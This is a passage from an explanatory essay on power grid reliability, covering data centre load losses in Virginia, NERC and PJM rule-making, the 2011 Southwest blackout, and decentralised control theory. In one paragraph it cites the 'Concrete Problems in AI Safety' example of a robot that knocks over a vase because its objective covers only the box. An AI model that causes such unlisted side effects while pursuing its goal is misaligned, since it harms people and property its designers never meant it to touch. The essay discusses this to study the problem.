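Customers' equipment can disconnect to protect itself, as the power plants in Spain did. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to their own batteries and generators after an ordinary fault on one transmission line. Their computers kept running, and no blackout followed. The event was the largest loss of demand of this kind for PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago.

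### How a data centre protects its computers

Each data centre has uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over at once when the grid's voltage falls too low. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes three designs:

| Design | What supplies the computers | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Battery units of 2–5 MW, each serving a large block of equipment | Automatic, once voltage recovers |
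| Rack-mounted | Many small batteries of 3–4 kilowatts | Automatic, once voltage recovers |
| Rotary | A spinning flywheel, until a diesel engine starts | Usually by hand |

The batteries need to last only until the voltage recovers or a backup generator starts.

The voltage threshold comes from the computers' tolerance. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told NERC that its members design to the ITIC curve (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*). Under this industry guideline, equipment should withstand a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds and a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. A short circuit on a nearby transmission line often takes the voltage well below 70%, and relays and circuit breakers typically need 40 milliseconds or more to clear it. The UPS therefore switches to battery even when the grid's protection works correctly.

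If the batteries return the load to the grid within seconds, the grid is hardly affected. But many sites have a counter that typically switches them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The site then stays off the grid until somebody reconnects it by hand. Wind turbines in South Australia had a similar limit on repeated dips in 2016.

### The counter and the line, 10 July 2024

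At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. An arrester protects a line from lightning, but this one left a permanent short circuit. The line's circuit breakers opened correctly, then tried to put the line back in service. Utilities program breakers to reclose automatically because most faults, such as lightning strikes, are over in a moment. This fault was still there, so each attempt caused another dip:

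| Seconds after the first dip | Cause | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arrester fails | 42 |
| 0.5 | Both ends of the line reclose | 66 |
| 15.9 | One end recloses | 58 |
| 21.3 | The other end recloses | 50 |
| 76.2 | The first end recloses again | 66 |
| 81.7 | The other end recloses again | 59 |

The dips cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres, whose own equipment disconnected it. Bauer counted around 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each.

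About 1,260 MW, most of the lasting loss, disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributed this loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. Three dips in 16 seconds would have triggered any counter set to three dips in a minute. To avoid this, the utility would have had to wait more than a minute between reclosing attempts, which would also keep a healthy line out of service for longer after a lightning strike.

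Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid, but the risk would increase as data centres grew.

### From 1,500 to 3,800 MW

A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. Cryptocurrency mines have also cut their demand during correctly cleared faults, according to NERC's *Incident Review Posted*, which announces a separate investigation of them.

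The event of 22 July 2026 began when one of the two wires in a bundle pulled out of its metal sleeve. The sleeve had apparently overheated because of badly tightened bolts. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's account together with preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility:

| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 a.m. | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
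| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips again |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time and stays open |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |
| 7:57:40–7:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
| 7:59:05–7:59:55 | Two reactors connect to absorb reactive power |

The attempts to reclose came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, within a second of the intervals in 2024. The first large loss came just after the second pair of attempts, which suggests that counters operated again. PJM said only that the data centres' response to low voltage was the likely cause.

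The second loss had a different trigger. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the first wave of departures raised the voltage, and the high voltage made more data centres leave. This is a cascade, though a weak one. If the method used earlier for line failures is applied to megawatts, the branching ratio is 1,099/4,069, or 0.27. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the net fall in demand, which PJM measured as 3,779 MW and Dominion as 3,869 MW.)

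Early reports put the loss at just over 3,000 MW. A news report by McLaughlin the next day described flickering lights and strange noises from household appliances in northern Virginia. Data centre owners returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024.

### Why no blackout followed

In each case the data centres had their own power, so they lost no service when they left the grid. Even the largest event removed only about 3.8% of PJM's demand. The relays isolated the faulty line correctly. PJM cut generation quickly and brought the imbalance back within its limit in about nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's rules allow. Generators near the data centres automatically adjusted their reactive power to hold down the voltage, and the capacitors and reactors provided the remaining voltage control.

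The size of the grid helped most with frequency. PJM is part of the grid east of the Rockies, so generators across that whole area respond to a loss in Virginia. The peak rise in frequency is roughly

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta P}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost demand and $\beta$ is the number of megawatts that moves the frequency by one hertz. NERC's figures for 2024 give a $\beta$ of 1,500/0.047, or about 32,000 MW per hertz. A loss of 3,000 MW should then raise the frequency by 0.094 hertz, and a loss of 3,800 MW by 0.119.

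The measured peak in July 2026 was 60.092 hertz. This almost exactly matches the prediction for the first wave alone, as expected if the second wave came a minute later. But PJM had measured nearly the whole fall in demand by 7:56:45, about a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. If both waves left together, the rise was almost a quarter smaller than predicted. An error of this size would not be surprising, because $\beta$ depends on which generators are running, and the calculation assumes that the frequency started at exactly 60 hertz on both days.

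The frequency data don't support the claim in Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) that the event threatened to destabilise the largest grid region in the United States. Dominion's two main data-centre areas have maximum demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, and if both disconnected completely at their peaks, the same formula predicts a rise of only 0.2 hertz. Voltage is a better reason for concern, because it rises most near the lost demand and had already triggered a second wave. The same loss would also change the frequency much more on a small separate grid such as the one in Texas.

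### How losing demand differs from losing a generator

Grid planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator. They keep other generators below full output so that these can produce more, and automatic load shedding covers any remaining shortfall. After a sudden loss of demand, generators have to produce less, but those already at their minimum output can't do so without shutting down, and load shedding would increase the surplus.

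*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) explains that too much supply can also lead to a blackout, because it can make power plants fail. Around Niagara in 1965, steam plants shut down to protect themselves from high frequency, which turned the surplus into a shortage. Lost demand also raises voltage, because the lines carry less load.

The N-1 criterion is a poor guide to how much demand might disappear, because it considers the loss of a single component, such as a generator, whose size planners know. The data centres that disconnected in 2024 were dozens of separate customers, each too small to matter alone, and the grid's operators did not know the settings that made them disconnect together. Their return also needs planning, because 3,000 MW reconnecting at once would cause a sudden shortage. NERC therefore recommends agreeing in advance how fast large customers may increase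 their demand.

### Why owners set their equipment to leave early

A data centre's owner has good reason to choose sensitive settings. Suppose that each switch to backup power costs $500 in fuel and wear, and that a crash costs $5 million. If $p$ is the chance that a dip would crash the computers, switching is worthwhile whenever

$$p > \frac{500}{5{,}000{,}000},$$

or one in 10,000. If the owner also had to pay $4,500 for the added risk to the grid, the threshold would rise to one in 1,000, and the site would ride through more dips.

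The risk that one data centre poses to the grid is hard to price because it depends on what the others do. A site that takes 25 MW of load off the grid does no harm by itself, so its owner can correctly regard its contribution as negligible, but 60 such sites disconnecting together remove 1,500 MW.

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (POWER Magazine, 2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, gives his personal view and argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies chose their settings when data centres were too small to affect the grid, then copied the designs from site to site, so the sites now disconnect together. He wants owners to coordinate their settings with utilities' reclosing sequences and to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours.

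Savalia also describes the drawbacks of riding through a dip. It lets the disturbance reach further into the building, some equipment needs new software or a redesign that would take years, and some existing sites can't do it at all. In return, he asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, since owners can't coordinate with a sequence they have never seen. This request is fair because the lasting loss in 2024 wouldn't have happened without both the counters and the repeated reclosing.

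PJM put more of the responsibility on data centre owners. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, according to PJM Inside Lines. He compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar inverters.

### Power swings from AI training

AI training can disturb the grid even when the grid has no fault. In an ordinary data centre, thousands of unrelated tasks start and stop at different times, so their changes in demand mostly cancel out. In a large training run, thousands of processors calculate together, then pause to exchange results. If a site draws 500 MW while calculating and 300 MW while exchanging, its demand rises and falls by 200 MW, perhaps every few seconds. A software error can also stop the whole run at once.

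Repeated swings in demand are a particular concern because large grids have natural oscillations with similar periods, such as the five-second oscillation in Europe before the 2025 blackout. A site whose demand swings at the same rate could strengthen such an oscillation. Operators can smooth the demand with batteries or by giving waiting processors useless calculations, though the calculations waste electricity. Neither NERC nor PJM attributed the losses in Virginia to training swings, so the swings are a separate risk with less evidence.

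### NERC's alert of May 2026

NERC had already sent utilities a set of recommendations about large computing loads. Their answers showed that most had no adequate procedures, and on 16 April 2026 its board voted to issue a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes such alerts as rare. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, set out seven actions for grid companies:

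1. Collect each site's settings, protection and expected rate of change in demand, and include them in computer models of the grid.
2. Study how much computing load each area can take, and which faults could make many sites leave together.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to another use, such as AI training.
4. Test each site before it enters service, if possible with voltage 10% above and below normal.
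5. Prevent ordinary faults from interrupting supply to computing sites, and work with owners on better ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites.

The fifth action sets a goal of losing no load after an ordinary fault, but this excludes reductions that customers start themselves, such as the one in Virginia. For these, NERC asks grid companies only to coordinate with customers "where possible".

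Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they did not have to carry out the actions. The data centres had no obligations, because NERC's standards did not apply to them.

### Registration and ride-through rules

NERC planned to close that gap by registering large computing sites. Its first draft covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more, but by August it had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. The 50 MW threshold could exclude much of the load that disconnects. The load points that disconnected in 2024 lost an average of 25 MW each, although several of them may have belonged to one site.

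On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The first standards cover connection requirements and data for models, but do not set a minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

Texas moved faster. In November 2025 ERCOT, the state's grid operator, proposed voltage and frequency ride-through rules for sites of at least 75 MW where computing makes up at least half of the demand (NERC, 2026). State regulators approved the rules on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August. They also control how quickly a site's demand returns after a disturbance. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a draft NERC paper recommended the Texas rules as a baseline for the rest of the continent, with local changes where studies justify them. The first sites built to the Texas standard were close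 to opening in November, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs the industry supplier ON.energy, argues that firm rules need not slow construction.

PJM proposed its own rules on 8 September. In PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026), David Souder, PJM's director of system operations, called the repeated losses of load "unsustainable". The draft text, PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. PJM also wants existing sites to comply after a transition period, which matters because the sites that disconnected in July will still be on the grid when new ones open.

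NERC's first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM then sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal included the ride-through rules, and *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes PJM giving the July event as the reason. PJM expects data centres to add 30,000 MW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, so many sites could connect before a continent-wide minimum standard exists. NERC's plan for the next set of standards is due on 1 March 2027 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*).

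## Why system-wide constraints are hard to build into local controllers

The ride-through rules for data centres turn one requirement of the grid into a limit that each site can check on its own equipment. A more ambitious proposal is to forbid every controller from endangering the whole system. In the notation of the first section, controller $i$ would still minimise its own cost $f_i(x_i)$ within its own limit, but it would also have to satisfy the system-wide constraint $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le 0$. This constraint is hard to build into a device, although it might seem to prevent every cascade described so far, because it rules out unsafe actions however much they would reduce that controller's cost.

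### Limits that a controller cannot measure

A controller cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure or infer. Automatic load shedding builds a system-wide constraint into local controllers, and it works because frequency is nearly the same across a grid, so each controller can measure it locally. Network backoff also builds one in, by responding to packet loss.

Voltage is harder to guard in this way because it varies from place to place. A power plant can measure the voltage at its own connection, but the danger to the grid also depends on how close other plants are to tripping. In the Iberian blackout, how close they were depended on relay settings at plants in several provinces.

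In the parallel-line example from the first section, a relay that reads 70 should do nothing if four lines are in service, because the safe load per line is then 75. With three lines in service, the safe load per line is only 66.7, so somebody needs to reduce the load. The relay's reading is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only that reading must be wrong in one of them.

The designer can avoid this by assuming the worst case of two lines and never loading any line above 50. That limit is safe with two, three or four lines, so the controller doesn't need to measure how many are in service. But it cuts the total that four lines may carry from 300 to 200, and somebody has to pay for the unused capacity.

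### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Controllers might instead infer what they can't measure from each other's behaviour. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small problem that shows how difficult this is. Two controllers, A and B, share the goal of bringing a number close to zero:

1. The number starts at a random value, typically about 5 units from zero.
2. A sees the number exactly and can shift it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the shift.
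3. B sees the shifted number with a random error of about 1 unit, and can shift it again for free.
4. The total cost is A's cost plus the square of the distance from zero that remains.

If B could measure the number exactly, B would cancel it and the total penalty would be zero. Neither controller has a local objective, so the difficulty comes entirely from dividing the information between them.

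When one controller has all the information in a problem of this type, the best rule is linear, as *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) explains. A linear rule makes the correction proportional to the measurement, like the thermostat formula in the first section. With divided information, a linear rule can do badly. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) compares the costs:

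| Rule for A | A's cost | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Witsenhausen's rule | 0.404 | 0.000002 | 0.404 |
| A later design found by computer | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

Under Witsenhausen's rule, A moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. A incurs a large penalty for these changes, but they also act as a message to B, which can tell the two values apart despite the error and remove almost all of whichever one is present.

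In a preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) give a proof of exactly when a linear rule is best in this problem. If A's cost is $k^2$ times the square of its shift and the starting value is typically 5, $k$ must be at least 1.98 for a linear rule to be best. In the standard problem, $k$ is 0.2. Below the boundary, no formula built from a finite number of polynomial or exponential pieces can describe A's best rule exactly. This result contradicts *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, which treated a $k$ of 1 as a case where a linear rule is best. The practical difference may be small, because Lu and Li do not claim that a simpler rule would perform much worse.

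Letting A send B its measurement would solve the problem if the message were immediate and exact, but Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty remains even when the controllers have a separate communication channel. In the variants they studied, rules that round the number to fixed levels always came within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost. Designers can therefore find good rules without finding the best one, but they can't assume that a rule suited to one fully informed controller will work for two partly informed ones.

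### The number of rules and failures to check

Real systems have many more controllers, which make decisions repeatedly. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies how hard it is to plan for controllers that share a goal but receive different information, and mentions power grids as an example. If one controller sees the full state of the system, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. The paper proves that no method can do this for every case when even two controllers see different things. The time needed in the worst cases almost certainly grows faster than exponentially.

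System-wide constraints are hard to build into local controllers partly because there are so many combinations of rules to search. Suppose each of two controllers receives a yes-or-no signal before each choice between two actions. Over three rounds, there are 14 possible signal histories for each controller. A rule assigns an action to each history, so each controller has $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible rules, and the pair has about 270 million combinations. Over four rounds, the number of combinations rises to about $10^{18}$, and over five to about $2 \times 10^{37}$. A single controller can avoid most of this search by keeping a running estimate of the system's state. Two controllers with different signals have no common estimate, so each one's best action also depends on which signals the other may have received.

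This result concerns finding the best plan in the worst case. Real grids have a structure that engineers can exploit, and a safe plan need not be the best one. But somebody still has to check that the plan is safe. For a grid with 10,000 components, and a fast simulation that takes a hundredth of a second per case, the work grows as follows:

| Components that fail together | Combinations | Time on one processor |
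|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | About 50 million | About 6 days |
| 3 | About 167 billion | About 53 years |

A thousand processors could check every set of three components in a 10,000-component grid in 19 days, but the load on the grid changes within minutes. Red Eléctrica counted at least nine incorrect disconnections in the 2025 blackout, and 10,000 components have about $3 \times 10^{30}$ sets of nine.

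Planners say they don't need to check every combination because most components are too far apart to affect each other much. Instead, engineers use experience and earlier studies to choose the combinations that matter. This works well unless the list omits something important, and a large blackout in the American Southwest in 2011 exposed several such omissions.

### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

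The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power in southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. It began when a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona tripped. The grid was supposed to survive the loss of any single line, and this one had tripped before without causing a cascade.

Power for San Diego shifted to smaller lines in the desert and to five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. Two transformers in the Coachella Valley had relays set to trip at 127% of the transformers' normal rating (FERC and NERC, 2012). The load immediately reached 130%, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. Most of the later trips pushed more current through the lines at San Onofre.

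An automatic scheme there would disconnect all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. Southern California Edison, the utility that owned the scheme, classed it as a "safety net" against rare events that could collapse the grid. Nobody had studied what would happen to San Diego if the scheme operated.

| Time (PDT) | Event | Current through the five lines afterwards (amps) |
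|---|---|---|
| 15:32:10 | A third desert transformer trips | About 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Transformers near Yuma, Arizona, trip | About 7,400 |
| 15:36:40–15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | About 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay trips another line | About 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A second automatic scheme trips generators in Mexico | About 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips a line east of San Diego | About 8,700 |
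| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects the five lines | 0 |

The second scheme was meant to protect a transformer from overload, but it operated when that transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating. The scheme disconnected 432 MW of generation that San Diego badly needed. In the investigators' simulation, if the scheme had tripped only the line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps, and the San Onofre scheme might not have operated.

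San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area were now an electrical island with far too little generation. Every stage of load shedding operated, and the frequency paused at about 57.2 hertz. Most generators in the island had relays set to trip at 57 hertz, but three in San Diego had theirs set at 57.3. Those three and several Mexican generators went offline, which helped push the frequency below 57, and the island collapsed. The two San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they were still connected to the grid to the north.

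When FERC and NERC simulated the same afternoon without the San Onofre scheme, San Diego and Baja California kept their power, with only minor overloads near the plant. The report contradicts itself on whether Yuma would have stayed on or collapsed. On this evidence, the scheme made the blackout much larger, although it was meant to limit one.

### When every option breaks a limit

The scheme at San Onofre satisfied its own constraint, bringing the current below 8,000 amps, but did so by violating another important limit, the need to keep San Diego supplied. In an emergency, there may be no action that satisfies every limit. If an island has 10,000 MW of demand and can generate only 8,500 MW, a controller that must never disconnect a customer and never let frequency collapse has no permitted action.

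Somebody therefore has to rank the limits, and engineering calculations alone do not determine the order. Suppose an operator can either disconnect 300 MW of customers or overload a line for twenty minutes, with a 5% chance of starting a cascade that cuts off 4,000 MW. The expected loss from the overload is 200 MW, so an operator following a rule to minimise expected loss would overload the line, while one following a rule that gives priority to avoiding cascades would disconnect the 300 MW.

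The best approach is to rank priorities in advance, as utilities do when they spare hospitals from load shedding. This works if the parties agree on the ranking and the list is complete. In Texas in 2021, most gas facilities were missing from the lists of critical customers. At San Onofre, one utility's automatic scheme effectively put the limit on its own lines ahead of its neighbour's supply, and nobody had compared the consequences of exceeding the limit with those of cutting the supply.

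### Braess's paradox and the price of anarchy

Controllers can make the whole system worse even if they never break a limit. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described an example in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. One route has a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the other has a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway always takes 20 minutes, and a narrow road with $n$ cars takes $n/50$ minutes. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each spends 10 minutes on a narrow road and 20 on a motorway, or 30 in total.

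The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the motorways. A narrow road never takes more than 20 minutes, so no driver saves time by choosing a motorway instead. All 1,000 drivers use both narrow roads, and the journey now takes 40 minutes. Closing the link would save everyone 10 minutes.

The price of anarchy measures this loss as the total cost when everyone minimises their own cost, divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 40/30, or 1.33. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that this is the highest possible ratio for any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic. Systems with abrupt limits have no such bound. In the town with three power lines, the relays cut off 210 units of demand, 21 times the 10 units that would have been enough.

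A rule against causing noticeable harm would not stop the drivers from taking a full narrow road, because one more car delays each of the others by only 1.2 seconds. Added together, those delays come to 20 minutes. A toll equal to the cost of the total delay could change the drivers' choices, but setting it requires measuring traffic on the whole road.

In a power grid, the physics of current takes the place of the drivers' choices. Suppose a power station at A supplies 180 units to a town at B by two routes, through C and through D. Each of the four lines can carry 100. The lines A–C and D–B have an impedance of 1, and C–B and A–D have an impedance of 2. Both routes have the same total, so each carries 90. The grid's owner then adds a line between C and D with an impedance of 1:

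| Line | Load before | Load after |
|---|---|---|
| A–C and D–B | 90 | 108 |
| A–D and C–B | 90 | 72 |
| C–D | – | 36 |

The relays on A–C and D–B now disconnect those lines. All 180 units have to take the one remaining path, A–D–C–B, which also trips, so adding a line has caused the town to lose power. Dirk Witthaut and Marc Timme found a related effect in simulated grids in 2012, where a new line could prevent generators from staying synchronized.

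Planners can catch this by calculating the flows on the whole network before they build, and operators sometimes disconnect a line to relieve others. The danger is greater when whoever decides on a change considers only part of the network. Checking that the new line stays within its own limit would not reveal the problem, since it carries only 36.

### Faults that controllers share

Failures caused by a shared fault combine differently from independent failures. Suppose a grid has 1,000 controllers and each fails on one day in 10,000, so that on average one fails every ten days. If the failures are independent, five or more controllers fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years, and the probability that all 1,000 fail on a given day is $10^{-4000}$.

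If 1,000 controllers each fail on one day in 10,000, and every failure comes from a fault they all share, then all 1,000 fail together about once in 27 years. Each controller's own record is the same as it would be if the failures were independent, so a regulator who only requires each controller to be 99.99% reliable would accept either case. Even if only one in 100 of each controller's failures comes from the shared fault, all of them fail together about once in 2,700 years.

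Buying controllers from several suppliers reduces this risk but complicates maintenance, and different products can still follow the same standard. Data centres in Virginia belong to competing companies and use several designs of backup power, yet many disconnected from the grid together because they had similar voltage limits.

### Harms that nobody listed

A constraint covers only what its designers specify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, was an early statement of this problem for AI systems. It describes a robot told to move a box across a room. If the objective covers only the box, nothing in the objective discourages the robot from knocking over a vase in its way. Designers can add the vase to the objective, but they can't list everything else in the room.

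Power equipment has the same weakness. Spain's renewable plants could keep to their required power factor while voltage rose. The scheme that disconnected the Mexican generators in 2011 also operated at the settings its designers chose, which did not account for San Diego's need for those generators.

Penalising a controller for any large change to its surroundings would spare the designer from listing every harm, but this suits settings where doing nothing is usually safe, such as a robot in a room. When a power grid is losing frequency, doing nothing is dangerous, and the right action is to disconnect a city's customers, which is a very large change. The penalty would have to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so the designer would again need a list of harms.

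Numerical limits can also allow harm that their authors meant to prevent. Suppose a rule allows a controller to cause an average loss of no more than 1 MW per day. A controller that causes a loss of 0.9 MW every day complies, but so does one that causes no loss for 9,999 days and a loss of 9,000 MW on the next, because both average 0.9 MW per day.

A limit on losses during the worst days would distinguish the two controllers. Over the worst 1% of days, the first loses an average of 0.9 MW and the second loses 90 MW. But an inspector needs evidence about those days to check the limit. The second controller has a 69% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, so a ten-year record without one would be weak evidence that it is safe. The problem is worse if blackout sizes follow a power law, because the average then depends heavily on events too rare to appear in the data.

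### Control barrier functions and safety filters

The most developed method for building limits into a controller is the control barrier function. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Every action $u$ must then satisfy

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The remaining margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its size. At the edge of the safe region it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts inside stays inside.

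For example, suppose a charging depot shares a line with a limit of 100, and $x$ is the line's total load. The margin is $h = 100 - x$. If the depot is the only thing changing the load, at $u$ units per minute, the inequality becomes

$$u \le \alpha(100 - x).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute, the depot may add 5 units per minute when the load is 50, 1 when it is 90, and none when it is 100.

A safety filter applies this rule to a controller that the designer does not fully trust. The controller proposes an action $u_0$, and the filter chooses the permitted action closest to it:

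$$\text{minimise } (u - u_0)^2 \quad \text{subject to } \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

If the depot's program requests 3 units per minute at a load of 90, the filter reduces this to 1. At a load of 50, it leaves the request unchanged. The filter addresses part of the problem well, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the program chose its action.

The guarantee depends on the filter measuring the total load, which raises the problem of observation again. The filter also needs a correct model of how its action changes that load, and an action strong enough to keep the load within the limit. If other customers are adding 5 units per minute and the depot can reduce its load by only 3, the depot can't stop the total from exceeding the limit once the line reaches it.

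Several filters can also interfere with one another. Suppose 20 depots each apply the rule above, using a reading of the total load that arrives once a minute. When the load is 90, each depot adds 1 unit, as the rule allows, and the load rises to 110. At the next reading, the filters require each depot to remove 1 unit, and the load returns to 90. If the depots always use their full allowance, this repeats indefinitely, as in the delayed control loop in the first section. Continuous readings would prevent the overshoot. So would dividing the allowance by 20, but each filter would then need the number of depots.

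Each depot could instead get a fixed share of the line, 5 units in this case. This requires only local measurements and is safe for the line, but when half of the depots are closed, the rest can't use the spare 50 units.

Choosing $h$ raises the problem of specification again. If $h$ is 8,000 minus the current, the San Onofre scheme counts as a crude safety device that worked. A better function would have included San Diego's supply, and the designer would then have discovered that the two limits conflict.

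### Distributed optimisation and its limits

Controllers can share a limit more efficiently by exchanging messages. In one common method of distributed optimisation, a coordinator sets a price $\lambda$ for using the line, and each controller chooses $x_i$ to minimise its own cost plus $\lambda x_i$. The coordinator then adjusts the price according to how far the total is from the capacity $C$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\Big(\sum_i x_i - C\Big)\Big).$$

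Suppose two depots would draw 80 and 60 units from a line with a capacity of 100 if the price were zero. Each reduces its use by one unit for every unit of price, and $\rho$ is 0.25. The price starts at zero, and total use falls from 140 to 120, 110, 105 and 102.5 over the next four rounds. The price approaches 20, at which the depots use 60 and 40 units. The coordinator needs only the total, so neither depot has to reveal its costs.

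The line is overloaded in every round until this process settles at the limit. A line that takes minutes to heat up can stay overloaded for a few seconds while the controllers negotiate, but a relay must respond to a short circuit in less than a tenth of a second. Whether the method settles also depends on the number of controllers. With eight depots of this kind and the same $\rho$, the total swings above and below the limit forever, and with more than eight the price adjustment overshoots further. A smaller $\rho$ avoids this but takes longer to settle.

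Delay has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of agents agreeing on a meeting time. Another assumption is that participants act honestly. A depot that ignores the price gets more power, just as a computer that never backs off gets more of a shared network link.

### Supervision from the centre

A central supervisor can measure what local controllers cannot and decide which limits take priority when they conflict, but it may not act in time to stop a cascade. In 2011, the western US grid had a reliability coordinator, run by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, with authority over the utilities and the widest view of the grid. According to FERC and NERC, it issued no orders during the 11 minutes of the cascade. Its operators were monitoring the power through the San Onofre lines, but they had no alarm for the 8,000-amp trigger and noticed the open circuit breakers only afterwards.

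California's grid operator was trying to reduce the flow by starting more generators, and believed it had 30 minutes to do so. The fastest of those generators needed 10 minutes. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customer load in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. Once the current passed 8,000 amps, only 26 seconds remained, which was too little time for any operator to act.

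Markets can solve this problem of time by halting trading, but a grid can rarely pause. Faster computers could let a central controller act within seconds, provided its measurements and communications keep working during the emergency. Central control would also concentrate the risk, since an error in the controller would affect every device it controls.

Supervisors can avoid some of these problems by studying the system beforehand and giving local controllers settings that work together, as engineers at Massena did before the 1965 blackout. In 2012, FERC and NERC recommended periodic reviews of how each automatic scheme interacts with the others. They found in simulations that if the San Onofre scheme operated by mistake, San Diego would probably lose power whenever its demand was above 3,500 MW. Demand exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, about a tenth of the year.

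## Learning controllers and AI agents in infrastructure, 2016 to 2026

FERC and NERC could simulate the San Onofre scheme because its engineers had written down its rule. A learned controller has no such written rule. Its designers choose a goal and a training method, and a computer adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the controller scores well. An engineer has to test the controller to find out when it will disconnect a line, and no set of tests can cover every condition on a real grid.

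Learning could help with the problem of narrow measurements. Unlike a relay, a learned controller can combine hundreds of readings and find responses that no engineer considered. But its behaviour is least predictable in conditions missing from its training data, and records from real grids contain few large blackouts because they are rare. Simulators can generate as many blackouts as the designer wants, but they include only the weaknesses that somebody knows about. For example, a simulator built before South Australia's 2016 blackout would have left out the wind turbines' limit on repeated voltage dips.

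The usual training method for such controllers is reinforcement learning. An agent takes an action, receives a reward and a new set of readings, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to more reward later. It looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

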